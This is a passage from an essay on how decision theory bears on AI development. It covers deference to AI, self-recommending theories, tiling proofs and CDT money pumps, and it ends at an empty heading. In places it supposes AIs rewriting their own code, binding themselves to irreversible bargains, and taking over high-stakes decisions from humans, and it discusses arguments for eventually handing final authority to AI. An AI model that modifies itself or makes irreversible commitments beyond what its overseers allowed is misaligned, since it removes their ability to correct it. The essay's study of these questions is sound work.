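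Steady improvement across generations wouldn't guarantee a better decision theory either, because a causal reasoner could build ever more capable and honest successors that all bargained like Son of CDT. Greenblatt admits that people can't effectively check an AI's work on conceptual questions like these, and that the AIs may also struggle to judge whether their successors are good enough.

His account contains a partial remedy, which is for people to defer to AIs on some tasks and not others. If the first AIs were trustworthy in every respect except strategic judgement, he says, humans could make the strategic choices until later AIs could take over. The same could apply to decision theory. AIs could search for counterexamples, calculate what each theory recommends, and run the company's ordinary research, while people decided which theory to adopt and whether to allow any commitment that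 can't be undone.

Greenblatt thinks people should move to full deference once the AIs are securely in the basin, because human thinking could quickly become too slow to compete. That reason applies less to decision theory than to most of the work he has in mind. If an irreversible acausal trade can wait ten years, the board doesn't have to think about it as fast as an AI would. But the board does need AIs that won't make the trade in the meantime, including through the way they design their successors.

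### The case for letting AI decide

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI. The essay is about moral decisions, but much of the reasoning carries over to decision theory. He thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people, because their makers can build them with moral aims, whereas evolution didn't shape humans to be moral. He adds that AIs could be far more intelligent and, in a period of very rapid change, could decide faster than any human.

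He considers whether humans should stay in charge and take advice from AI, and compares this to giving an amateur a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. If AIs make better decisions than people, the AI will usually be right when the two disagree. For a time, a human working with a chess program could beat a stronger program, and he expects a similar temporary period in which human and AI judgement together do best.

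Giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves is a bad idea because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and an amateur who overruled him and lost would have to admit the loss. But when a human board and an AI disagree about whether to pay in the counterfactual mugging, they disagree partly about what counts as winning. The AI may well be right, but its record at chess, engineering or company management is weak evidence that it is.

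Bentham's Bulldog has a better argument against relying on advice. People often ignore moral conclusions they dislike, and many who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. They have also already made the changes they found easy, so the mistakes that remain, where AI advice would be most valuable, will tend to be the ones they are most reluctant to correct.

The same could happen with decision theory. If updateless reasoning is correct, a good adviser might tell the board to give up something valuable for the sake of a possibility that the board already knows didn't happen. The board would probably refuse, and it would be wrong. But if the adviser had made a subtle mistake, the board's reluctance would be the last thing preventing a disaster, and the board might not be able to tell which situation it was in.

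He responds to the worry that a transfer of power would be irreversible by arguing that keeping power in human hands carries a similar risk, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. That's a fair point about power in general, but it's less persuasive about the choice of a decision theory, because people who wait a year can usually still delegate the question, while an AI that has bound itself to a bargain can't take it back. Waiting would be irreversible too if an opportunity disappeared while people deliberated.

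He doesn't favour an immediate transfer either. He wants strong evidence that the AIs are aligned, good at philosophy, stable in their preferences and still willing to change their values for good reasons. He also wants them to prove themselves first on smaller decisions, such as running a company, and wants a period when people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. If the transfer happens early, he would like a legal process that lets humans take power back. A supporter of human leadership could accept nearly all of this for the next several years, and would disagree mainly about whether humans should ever give up the final decision.

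Bentham's Bulldog also wants developers' documents on model behavior to commit the models to the true moral theory, if there is one. He approves of a passage in which Anthropic hopes that its model Claude will be good according to a "true, universal ethics" binding on all rational agents, if one exists. If it doesn't, Claude should follow any privileged consensus that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions grew in ways people endorsed. If there is no such consensus, Claude should follow the ideals in Anthropic's document, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

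This is indirect normativity with two fallbacks. The passage doesn't mention decision theory, and "ethics" may not cover it. The passage also concerns where Claude's ethics should end up, so it gives Claude no guidance on how to bargain with a predictor while decision theory is still unsettled. Anthropic could write a similar passage for decision theory, but would also have to name an interim theory or list the choices that Claude should bring to people.

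Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise for people who don't want to give up control. Humans could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and AIs could decide how to use the rest of the universe according to their best moral judgement. He thinks most people care little about distant galaxies, so they would lose little they value.

The compromise would give AI the decisions most contested in decision theory first. On Earth, people can often use contracts, courts and repeated dealings to make cooperation worthwhile whichever theory is right. Those methods don't work with agents too far away to affect, so acausal trade matters most for the distant resources that the compromise gives to AI. Greenblatt would do almost the opposite, having AIs manage the urgent dangers near home while people keep the long-run decisions about space. His division suits decision theory better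 because it gives people the decisions that can wait.

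## Whether a theory that recommends itself is thereby adequate

A developer who leaves decision theory to an AI would like to know when the AI has finished. One natural test is whether the AI, after examining how it makes choices, wants to keep making them that way. CDT fails this test in a world with copies and predictors, and many people hold that against it. But passing doesn't necessarily make a theory good. The AI judges the result using the theory being tested, so a pass and a failure are both hard to interpret.

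### Judging a theory by its own standard

Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so one can apply a decision theory to it. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes this idea precise. A *comprehensive strategy* specifies what an agent would do in every decision problem it could face, given its beliefs, its values and the available acts. A decision theory can rank these strategies by expected utility, as it ranks acts. The theory is *self-recommending* if the strategy of always following it is among the highest-ranked.

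A theory's failure to recommend itself does not always count against it. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but expects to forget this before she can bet, would rather be a person who always bets on heads, but only because of her poor memory. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to learn from evidence in the standard way, keep the same values and never lapse from their theory. Even for these agents, CDT and EDT fail to recommend themselves.

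CDT does not recommend itself when a predictor will later read the agent's code, because a disposition to take one box would then have better effects than CDT's disposition to take both. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that someone who can commit to one box in advance should do so, but thinks nobody can rationally *decide* to take one box after the prediction. On his view, a person who had committed herself would take it automatically, without making a decision.

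EDT fails when the agent expects to learn something it would rather not act on. Meacham takes an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. The Yankees are plainly the better bet:

Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

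Before each bet, however, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox either way, because a win there pays $2 instead of $1 and a loss costs $1 instead of $2. It can therefore expect to lose $7 over the series, whereas an agent that ignored the predictor could expect to win $7. The EDT agent can work this out before the first game, and by its own standard it would rather be the agent that ignores the predictor. I. J. Good argued in 1967 that an informed decision is always at least as good, in expectation, as an uninformed one. Schwarz calls that conclusion "clearly false", and this series of bets is a counterexample for EDT.

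An updateless agent has no such regret, because it acts on the plan that looked best before the news arrived. Meacham proposed a very similar rule, *committal decision theory*, about three months before Wei Dai's post on UDT. An agent following this rule ranks strategies by its initial beliefs and values, then does what the best one prescribes for its present situation. In the baseball example, it bets on the Yankees.

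Meacham admits that rules like his have counterintuitive consequences of their own. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, whatever the player sees, so their followers usually find the million-dollar box empty. Meacham's rule, in its evidential form, recommends taking only the million-dollar box, so its followers usually get the million. But if the predictor mistakenly leaves that box empty, they still take only that box, even though they can see it is empty, and leave the $1,000 behind.

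### When a correct theory recommends another

A theory that fails to recommend itself might still be true. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called a theory *self-effacing* if it tells people to make themselves believe a different theory, and argued that such a theory could still be true.

Schwarz's blackmail example shows how this could happen. A man has a secret that would ruin him if it were exposed, so if a blackmailer discovered it, he would do better to pay. But nobody would blackmail him if people knew he was too proud to pay. Suppose he could take a pill today that would make him that proud. A causal theorist can consistently tell him to take the pill and also think that refusing to pay would be irrational if somebody blackmailed him anyway, because both judgments follow from the same standard.

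CDT could therefore be the correct standard even if it is a poor procedure. That somewhat reassures a philosopher who defends CDT, but it is less reassuring to a developer who wants an AI to keep using CDT, because the AI would take the pill if it could.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend CDT differently. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that all the offers fit into an hour. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. One more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking this one. If she is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, CDT recommends taking every piece, and she loses the Garden. In Meacham's version, the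 whole apple is worth 1 and losing the Garden is worth −10, so she ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused everything.

Eve would be fine if she could *bind* herself, that is, irrevocably commit to a plan such as taking only the first million pieces. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". To make this easier to accept, they replace her with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and each caring only about her. Adviser 37 knows that he can't affect what the others say. Whatever they say, Eve does better with piece 37 than without it, so he recommends taking it. The others reason the same way, and Eve loses the Garden even though no adviser has given bad advice about his own piece.

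The claim behind this defence is that a theory's bad results don't count against it if they occur only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham calls this the *Binding Principle*. It would also excuse EDT in the baseball example, because an EDT agent that could bind itself would commit to betting on the Yankees before the predictor spoke.

Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem from one who can't. He draws a comparison with a man who must go to either Damascus or Aleppo, knowing that Death has predicted his choice and is waiting there. Under CDT, whichever city he settles on immediately looks worse than the other. If he had a coin that Death couldn't predict, he could toss it to choose a city and have a 50% chance of surviving. That gives him a good reason to want such a coin, but it doesn't help him if he lacks one, and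 it doesn't justify a theory that guides him poorly.

Meacham grants that the excuse would work if no theory could do better without binding, but committal decision theory can. If Eve follows it, she does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, so she stops after some large number of pieces even though nothing forces her to.

Arntzenius and his co-authors considered an Eve who makes a plan that she is free to revise. They think the plan would not help her, because after a million pieces she still does better to take one more. They also hold that an agent whose every choice is rational cannot be criticized as irrational, even if the choices together are disastrous. Meacham instead counts the disaster against the rule that produced it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* makes the disaster harder to dismiss, because it points out that agents like Eve are vulnerable to a *money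 pump*, a series of trades that drains them of money, even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

An AI that can edit its own code has the ability Eve lacks, at least for choices it can foresee. The Binding Principle would therefore defend CDT as a theory in many of the cases that concern developers, but the AI would not keep following CDT, because it would bind itself to something else.

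### Why passing is not enough

A theory that recommends itself at least gives a self-modifying agent no reason to abandon it. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis considered how much such stability is worth in theories of inference.

An *inductive method* is a rule for turning evidence into degrees of belief. People can use one to estimate anything, including the accuracy of inductive methods. Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He compares choosing a method to choosing a consumer magazine when the magazines also rank each other. If a shopper trusts one magazine and it ranks another above itself, she should switch. Nobody can stably trust a method that isn't immodest, so Lewis considers immodesty necessary. It is also very easy to achieve. He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who checks whether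 crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball, where she sees the answer "Yes".

Lewis also asked whether immodesty could choose between more respectable methods. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described a family of them that differ only in how cautiously they learn. Suppose that things come in *k* kinds, and that someone has examined *s* things and found *sᵢ* of kind *i*. Each method adds λ imaginary things to the sample, divided equally among the kinds, and uses the resulting proportions:

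P(the next thing is of kind *i*) = (*sᵢ* + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ)

If balls are either red or white and the only one drawn so far was red, the probability that the next is red is 2/3 under the method with λ = 2 and 1 under the method with λ = 0.

Lewis argued that, on a standard measure of accuracy, exactly one method in the family is immodest for any given sample, which would seem to settle the choice. But when every ball drawn so far has been the same colour, that method is λ = 0, which is certain of the next ball's colour after a single draw. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable, and suggested reconsidering the measure of accuracy or looking beyond Carnap's family. A critic replied that Lewis had set up his equations wrongly and that all the acceptable methods in the family are immodest, in which case immodesty wouldn't help to choose between them. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*,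 Lewis still described immodesty as apparently a condition of stable trust, which is a much weaker claim than that it identifies the right method.

Bad decision theories can recommend themselves just as easily as good ones. One example is the rule "do whatever is on this list", where the list includes an instruction never to change the list. An agent that judged everything by this rule would keep it, however badly the agent fared. Son of CDT would be a more serious example if Yudkowsky is right that it is stable and easy to exploit.

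A theory that takes results into account can't recommend itself in every environment, because somebody could always arrange for a rival to get better results. Suppose a rich eccentric will inspect an AI's code next week and pay it $1 million if it isn't using UDT. A UDT agent that wanted money, and had nothing to lose by changing, would rewrite itself to use another theory. The eccentric could make the same offer against CDT or EDT.

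Schwarz gives a subtler example, which he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The player again chooses between an opaque box and both boxes, but the demon put the million in only if the player would take both boxes in the *original* Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge. Those who do get $1,000 if they would take one box in the original, and $1,001,000 if they would take both. Schwarz sees no reason to think the Revenge more far-fetched or less fair than the original. One of his readers disagreed, arguing that people face something like Newcomb's problem whenever others judge whether to trust them, whereas few people set out to punish the trustworthy.

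UDT can recommend itself even to an agent that expects both games. Let *n* be the chance of meeting the original game and *r* the chance of meeting the Revenge, with perfect predictors in each. A policy of taking one box gains $999,000 × *n* in the original and costs $1,000,000 × *r* in the Revenge. An updateless agent would adopt the policy if *n* were at least slightly larger than *r*, and otherwise take both boxes. In either case, it would have no reason to stop being updateless. The eccentric is a greater threat to UDT's recommendation of itself because he pays agents for how they think, whatever they do.

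### Proofs that an agent would keep its procedure

Researchers have tried to prove when an agent would choose not to modify itself. A set of an agent's properties *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change them, so that they repeat from one moment to the next like the pattern on a tiled floor. In March 2025, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport described this as a kind of trust, where an agent trusts its later self if it would not modify that self if given the opportunity.

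Early work on tiling concerned agents that act only on proof. For example, an AI that runs a chemical plant might open a valve only when it can prove from its axioms that doing so is safe. If it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, it can't check in advance every proof the successor will find. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any act these axioms prove safe really is safe.

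A theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits when the AI can prove this guarantee. If a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves "if *S* is provable from these axioms, then *S* is true", it also proves *S*. The AI could therefore prove the guarantee for a particular valve only if it could already prove that the valve was safe, in which case it wouldn't need the successor's judgement. If it could prove the guarantee for every statement, it could prove every statement, including that a lethal valve was safe. It could safely approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor's own successor would need weaker axioms still.

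Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't prove that such agents tile. Demski and his co-authors give what they call sketches of proofs that two versions of UDT tile.

In the later version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. The proof assumes that the world is *fair*, meaning that the value of a policy depends only on how the agent outwardly behaves. A fair world may punish agents for walking east, but not for being written in C++. Suppose a policy includes self-modification, such as a robot resoldering its own circuits. The robot could instead pretend to use the soldering iron and then behave exactly as the modified robot would have. In a fair world, the pretence is worth just as much, and it was already one of the robot's options, so the robot gains nothing by modifying itself.

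The paper describes this result as unsatisfying because one enormous calculation has already settled everything, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. No powerful system could work that way. The paper's goal is an agent that can trust its later self without knowing in advance what that self will do.

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, is more promising because it chooses one action at a time. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a green or a red button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent gives its other choice a probability *q* of being green, pressing green is worth $10 × *q* and pressing red is worth $5 × (1 − *q*). Red is worth more whenever *q* is below one third, so the agent could choose red twice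 and earn only $5. It would then have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

The second theorem avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent never faces such traps. The paper acknowledges that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

Their third theorem comes closer to what they want. In it, the agent knows that its later choice will follow the UDT 1.0 rule but not what that choice will be, and it can still conclude that modifying itself would be no improvement. The theorem further assumes that each modification can alter only one of the agent's responses and can't lead to more modifications, and that a forced response is worth the same as one given freely. The agent must also expect its separate choices to fit together, and must estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it already knew which action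 that was. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

These results show that an updateless agent can pass the test, though only under highly simplified assumptions. None of the proofs requires the agent to have good values or a sensible prior. The theorems establish only that self-modification wouldn't be an improvement, so the agent could still modify itself to gain an advantage that the assumptions exclude. For instance, an AI that paid for its own electricity might prefer a cheaper procedure that behaved the same way.

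The prior is a serious problem for any real system. An agent's beliefs before it has had time to think may be almost arbitrary, as the authors point out, so the plan that looked best at the start may be a poor one. They would like such an agent to act on what it has since worked out unless it has a good reason not to. They have conjectures about how to achieve this, but no theorem yet.

### The agent an engineer would build

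Both the tiling results and Yudkowsky's case for logical theories judge a decision theory partly by what it would be like to be an agent that follows it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz compares this to asking which decision rule an engineer should give an agent that is meant to maximize its lifetime utility. He thinks the question makes sense but doesn't think the answer determines which choices are rational.

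Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin someone unless she pays $1, and she is certain never to face a similar situation again. Someone who follows CDT pays. Someone who follows functional decision theory (FDT) refuses and is ruined, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz finds this insane, since it is too late to avoid the threat. A selfish follower of FDT may well do better over a lifetime in which she could meet many blackmailers. But Schwarz thinks a more adequate test is how well each theory does across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

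He also argues that FDT can make recommendations that no engineer would want. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. CDT recommends that he remain childless, since his choice can't undo his birth, and he would have a much better life if he followed it.

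Schwarz would get the useful behaviour by changing what the agent wants. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two identical prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. A CDT agent that cared equally about both sentences would stay silent, because silence reduces the total from ten years to two if the other prisoner is silent and leaves it at ten if the other confesses. A CDT agent with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz says that to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

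It could arise much more often for software, which people can copy and inspect. And a developer might be reluctant to build an AI so proud that it would accept ruin to punish a blackmailer. Schwarz's objection still matters for delegation because the developer, like the engineer, has to ask which AI would do best by her values in the world she expects it to face. An AI that endorses its own decision theory has judged that theory by the AI's own values and expectations, and it may also have counted success in a way she would reject.

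## Whether reflective agents would converge on one theory

Suppose two companies each build a capable AI and leave decision theory to it. The two systems have the same goals and unlimited time to reflect, but one starts out following CDT and the other EDT. If both would settle on the same theory, neither company has to worry much about which theory its system started with. Otherwise, a developer who delegates the question still influences the answer through the system's starting theory.

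Two reflective systems could converge by accepting the same theory of rational choice. They could also converge only in how they act in the situations that matter, as causal and evidential theorists already do when they study for exams. A third possibility is that reflective agents fall into a few classes, depending on their starting points. Developers would then have fewer possible outcomes to worry about, but they would still have to start their system in the right class.

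### Reasons to expect agreement

Two AI systems that know the same arguments and weigh them well might disagree about decision theory less than people do. People sometimes change their minds about Newcomb's problem after hearing an argument, and an AI that has read the literature knows the main objections to its own theory. But knowing the same arguments isn't enough, since specialists who have read the same papers for decades still disagree. The AIs would also have to be better than the specialists at weighing those arguments.

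If one decision theory is true, good reasoners might all find it, just as mathematicians who have never met sometimes prove the same theorem. This requires that reasoning can detect the truth, even though nobody can check a decision theory the way mathematicians check a proof.

The most concrete argument for convergence is that bad decision theories lose agents money, which gives even agents with no interest in philosophy a reason to switch. Eli Tyre, who began the 2026 LessWrong discussion of MIRI's priorities, expected an early AI to work out how its decision theory made it exploitable or prevented it from cooperating, find the best solution, and adopt it. If only one theory avoids losing money, agents that started from different theories might all end up adopting it.

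### Two boxes at a dollar each

Newcomb's problem is a poor test of that argument, because an agent following CDT leaves with $1,000 and thinks it did as well as it could. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that costs such an agent money, even though the agent could decline and lose nothing.

A seller has two closed boxes, priced at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do, and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is 75% likely to be right. Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25% chance that it contains the money, so on average he loses 25 cents:

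0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent buys neither box, and so does an agent following one of the logical theories. A CDT agent reasons that the boxes are already full or empty. Let *p₁* be the probability it gives to the seller having expected it to buy the first box, *p₂* the second box, and *p₀* neither. These add up to 1, and the seller filled every box she expected it to leave:

P(first box is full) = *p₀* + *p₂*

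P(second box is full) = *p₀* + *p₁*

The two probabilities add up to 1 + *p₀*, so at least one must be 50% or more. By the agent's calculation, the box with that probability is worth at least $1.50. It costs $1, so CDT recommends buying it, for an expected profit of at least 50 cents.

As soon as the agent has paid, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. An agent that accepted the offer a hundred times would lose about $25. But it may not learn from these losses to stop buying. A box is empty only if the seller expected the agent to buy it, and in that case she put $3 in the other box. So by CDT's standard, an agent that finds its box empty should have bought the other box rather than refused both.

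The seller can profit even if her predictions are right only 55% of the time, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The agent then values one of them at $1.05 or more, buys it for $1, and loses 5.5 cents on average. Anyone who can predict a CDT agent has a financial reason to make it this offer. This makes the case harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, where someone who doubts that the predictor will ever turn up might decide that taking both boxes does no harm in practice.

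Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The agent can't bind itself on Monday to refuse the boxes. It knows it will buy one and expects to lose 25 cents, so it pays the 20 cents, although it could have kept its money by refusing both offers. An agent that followed EDT on Monday would also pay if it knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday.

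A CDT agent that could rewrite itself would treat past and future predictions differently, as CDT agents do in Newcomb's problem. It would make itself refuse both boxes if the seller had not yet made her prediction, but not if she had. The prospect of losing money therefore makes a CDT agent act like an EDT agent towards sellers who have not yet predicted its choice. This supports the claim that agents would act alike in many cases, but not the claim that they would come to accept the same theory.

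### How a causal theorist could respond

Oesterheld and Conitzer set out the replies open to CDT's defenders and argue against most of them. A defender could deny that the seller can predict the buyer, since he could toss a coin to choose a box. If she has filled one of them, he then makes 50 cents on average. But CDT never requires him to toss the coin, because tossing it is never better than taking the box that looks more valuable. An agent that settled ties alphabetically would follow CDT and remain predictable. A seller who could see the coin might also empty both boxes whenever the buyer tossed it. CDT would then recommend against tossing it, and he would be predictable again. The reply is weakest when the buyer is a deterministic program whose code the seller has, because she can predict its choice perfectly by running it.

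A defender of CDT could also call the case irrelevant because it falls outside the theory's intended scope. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. Even if predictable agents are outside CDT's scope, people who build them still need a theory for them.

The defender could also accept the certain loss and say that an agent's perspective may reasonably change between Monday and Tuesday. Causal theorists already say this about someone who would pay to commit to one box before Newcomb's predictor examines her but takes both boxes afterwards. In that case, though, she loses her influence over what is in the box when the predictor examines her. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the agent loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday.

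The reply that matters most for convergence is to repair CDT. For instance, the buyer could decline to settle on one set of probabilities. He could consider one on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is, and judge each option by its worst case:

| | If the first box is 25% likely to be full and the second 75% | If the first box is 75% likely to be full and the second 25% | Worst case |
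|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first box | −$0.25 | $1.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy the second box | $1.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

He buys neither box and keeps his money, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is worth $1,000 more on every set of probabilities. An agent could therefore respond to the losses without moving closer to EDT or LDT on the question that originally divided them.

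Another repair is for the agent to follow the plan it would have committed to before its first decision. On Monday it would refuse to pay the 20 cents, because refusing both offers is certain to cost less. But if Tuesday's offer came by itself, the agent would have no earlier decision to plan from and would still buy a box. What the agent does could also depend on trivial details. Suppose it decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines it on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. It would take one box, because the peppermint decision makes its planning start before the examination, but without that decision it would take both.

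Causal theorists who want to repair their theory also disagree about what to keep. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* describes a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to burn it, and she can stop only one of them. She knows from history books that the library burned. If she is about to stop the left general, the right one must have the orders, so CDT recommends stopping the right one. Once she is about to do that, CDT recommends stopping the left one.

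Several philosophers have proposed versions of CDT whose advice doesn't change as the chooser makes up her mind. Gallow proves that, given some modest assumptions, every such version violates a causal form of the *Sure Thing Principle*. Roughly, the principle says that if two options are equally good supposing some event outside one's control doesn't happen, one should compare them by supposing that it does. For example, if nobody will collect on a bet if the world ends tonight, a person deciding whether to bet can suppose that the world will survive. Orthodox CDT satisfies the principle, but its advice is unstable. Gallow prefers stability, but others could reasonably choose the principle, and the proof doesn't establish which they should value more.

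EDT also has cases in which an agent would pay in advance to stop itself from acting as the theory recommends, such as the baseball bets and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Even if losses led agents to abandon both theories, they could adopt different replacements.

### Values, priors and starting points

One reply to Tyre was that decision theory has several "fixpoints", or stable places where self-improvement could stop, and that CDT develops into Son of CDT rather than functional decision theory. Yudkowsky makes the same point about settings that an agent would choose to keep.

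The participant who suggested decision-theoretically corrigible AI compared decision theory to values, and expected a CDT agent and an EDT agent to rewrite themselves into different agents.

A critic in the discussion found this very implausible and asked whether greater intelligence didn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with copies of themselves. The reply was that CDT agents would rewrite themselves to cooperate with copies, but the resulting agents would still behave differently from the successors of EDT agents. According to the discussion, the difference is that a CDT agent would make itself cooperate only with twins whose actions its commitment could influence. It would not trade with a twin so far away that no signal could ever reach it.

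The critic suggested comparing decision theory to a Bayesian prior instead of to values, and didn't claim that all agents would converge. Suppose two people disagree about how often a coin lands heads, but neither rules out any possibility. After a thousand tosses, they will nearly agree. A third person who gives probability zero to everything except a fair coin will keep believing it is fair, whatever the tosses show. People with different priors therefore converge within classes. The critic thought that decision theories might do the same and guessed that all actual minds would fall into a single class, but wasn't confident of this and said that nobody had studied it.

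An agent that judges everything by orthodox CDT is, in one respect, like the person who is certain that the coin is fair. It gives no weight to any connection between a choice and an outcome unless the choice causes the outcome, so no number of empty boxes will persuade it to count other connections. An agent unsure between CDT and EDT would be more like the first two people. But an argument or result would change its confidence in either theory only if it already had some view about what would count in favour of each, and two uncertain agents could differ about that.

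The comparison with values also doesn't show that agents will fail to converge on one decision theory. The critic pointed out that people, and probably AIs, only partly understand their own values and have to work them out by reasoning. That reasoning depends partly on how they think about evidence and choice, so agents that converge on how to think about these may also converge somewhat in their values.

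Both sides could accept that agents from different starting points would often act alike. Copies in one data centre can usually influence one another, or expect that they descend from the same rewrite, so even the successors of CDT agents may cooperate there. The two sides disagree mostly about cases involving predictions that other agents have already made, or agents that can't be influenced at all. A developer who hopes to gain from acausal trade would have to consider these cases, but one who cares only about running a power grid could ignore much of the disagreement.

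### What counts as winning

It may seem that agents could settle the matter by comparing results and adopting whichever theory wins. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that this is impossible without first deciding what winning means, and that the rival theories disagree about exactly that. Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor has at least two scoreboards:

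| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings of players who make this choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Winnings if the million is there | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Winnings if the million is not there | $0 | $1,000 |

One-boxers do better in the first row, and two-boxers do better in the other two, because each of those compares players who face the same boxes. An evidential theorist uses the first row and a causal theorist uses the others, and neither has made an arithmetical mistake. Someone who says that one-boxers win because they go home richer has already chosen the first row. Similarly, in the counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays comes out ahead on average over both sides of the coin, but loses $100 if one counts only the side that came up.

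Clifton and DiGiovanni look for a more neutral standard. Everyone can agree that an agent shouldn't choose a plan if it is certain that another available plan is better. This standard counts against paying the seller 20 cents on Monday, but a very wide range of agents can meet it. Arguments of this kind show that an agent should behave *as if* it had some set of probabilities and maximized expected utility. They don't establish which probabilities it should have, or that it must actually calculate that way. An agent with imprecise probabilities can also meet the standard if it chooses its plans carefully.

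Agents could instead keep whatever methods have worked best so far. Some learning methods come close to the best possible performance if they get unlimited attempts. But an agent that makes an irreversible bargain doesn't get another attempt, and nobody has a record of how past decisions affected the far future. An agent also needs some reason to think that whatever made a method succeed on old problems is still present in a new one. Another record of success can't supply that reason, because relying on that record would require the same assumption.

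Finally, agents could judge a theory by whether it recommends what seems obviously right. Their existing opinions about Newcomb's problem would then be part of the test, so causal and evidential theorists would each conclude that their own theory passes.

Some readers of *Winning isn't enough* doubted that anyone believed the view it attacks. One offered a better defence of winning: a choice can affect which situations ever arise. An agent that would take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem will seldom see the large prize, so how much it would win when the prize is there matters little. That is a good reason to look at policies, but updateless theorists accept it and causal theorists reject it, so it can't serve as a neutral test between them.

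Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that agents also need principles they find compelling in their own right, such as preferring simpler hypotheses. They add that people can improve these principles by reflecting on them, as they do in ethics, so their argument doesn't rule out convergence, but it does mean that two agents could agree on every payoff and still disagree about which theory did better.

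DiGiovanni has since argued that a strong feeling about what to do in a particular case isn't a reason to do it. Most people feel that they should cooperate with an exact copy of themselves. Functional decision theory explains why by treating the chooser as an algorithm that both copies run. DiGiovanni questions whether he is an algorithm, since he seems to himself to be just a human, and he doesn't think he should change his mind about this just to justify cooperating. An AI running in a thousand places might find it much more natural to think of itself as an algorithm. A person and an AI could therefore both reflect carefully in the way he recommends and reach different theories.

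### What people choose

Philosophers have not converged. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal 2026 study of language models, summarizes two PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers that asked about Newcomb's problem. In the 2020 survey, the most popular answer was to take both boxes, chosen by about 39%. In the other, about 31% favoured two boxes (about 60% of those who picked a side), 21% favoured one, and 47% gave some other answer.

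In surveys of non-philosophers, respondents tend to split almost evenly on Newcomb's problem, with one-boxing slightly ahead in the larger surveys. Nozick reported that nearly everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they divided almost evenly over which answer was right.

These results are evidence that shared arguments don't quickly produce agreement. They are weaker evidence about ideal reflection, since most people in the surveys have spent little time on the problem and none of them can rewrite how they decide. The surveys also cover only one case. Two people might both take one box, one because of EDT and the other because of LDT, and still disagree about whether to chew the gum.

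### What language models choose

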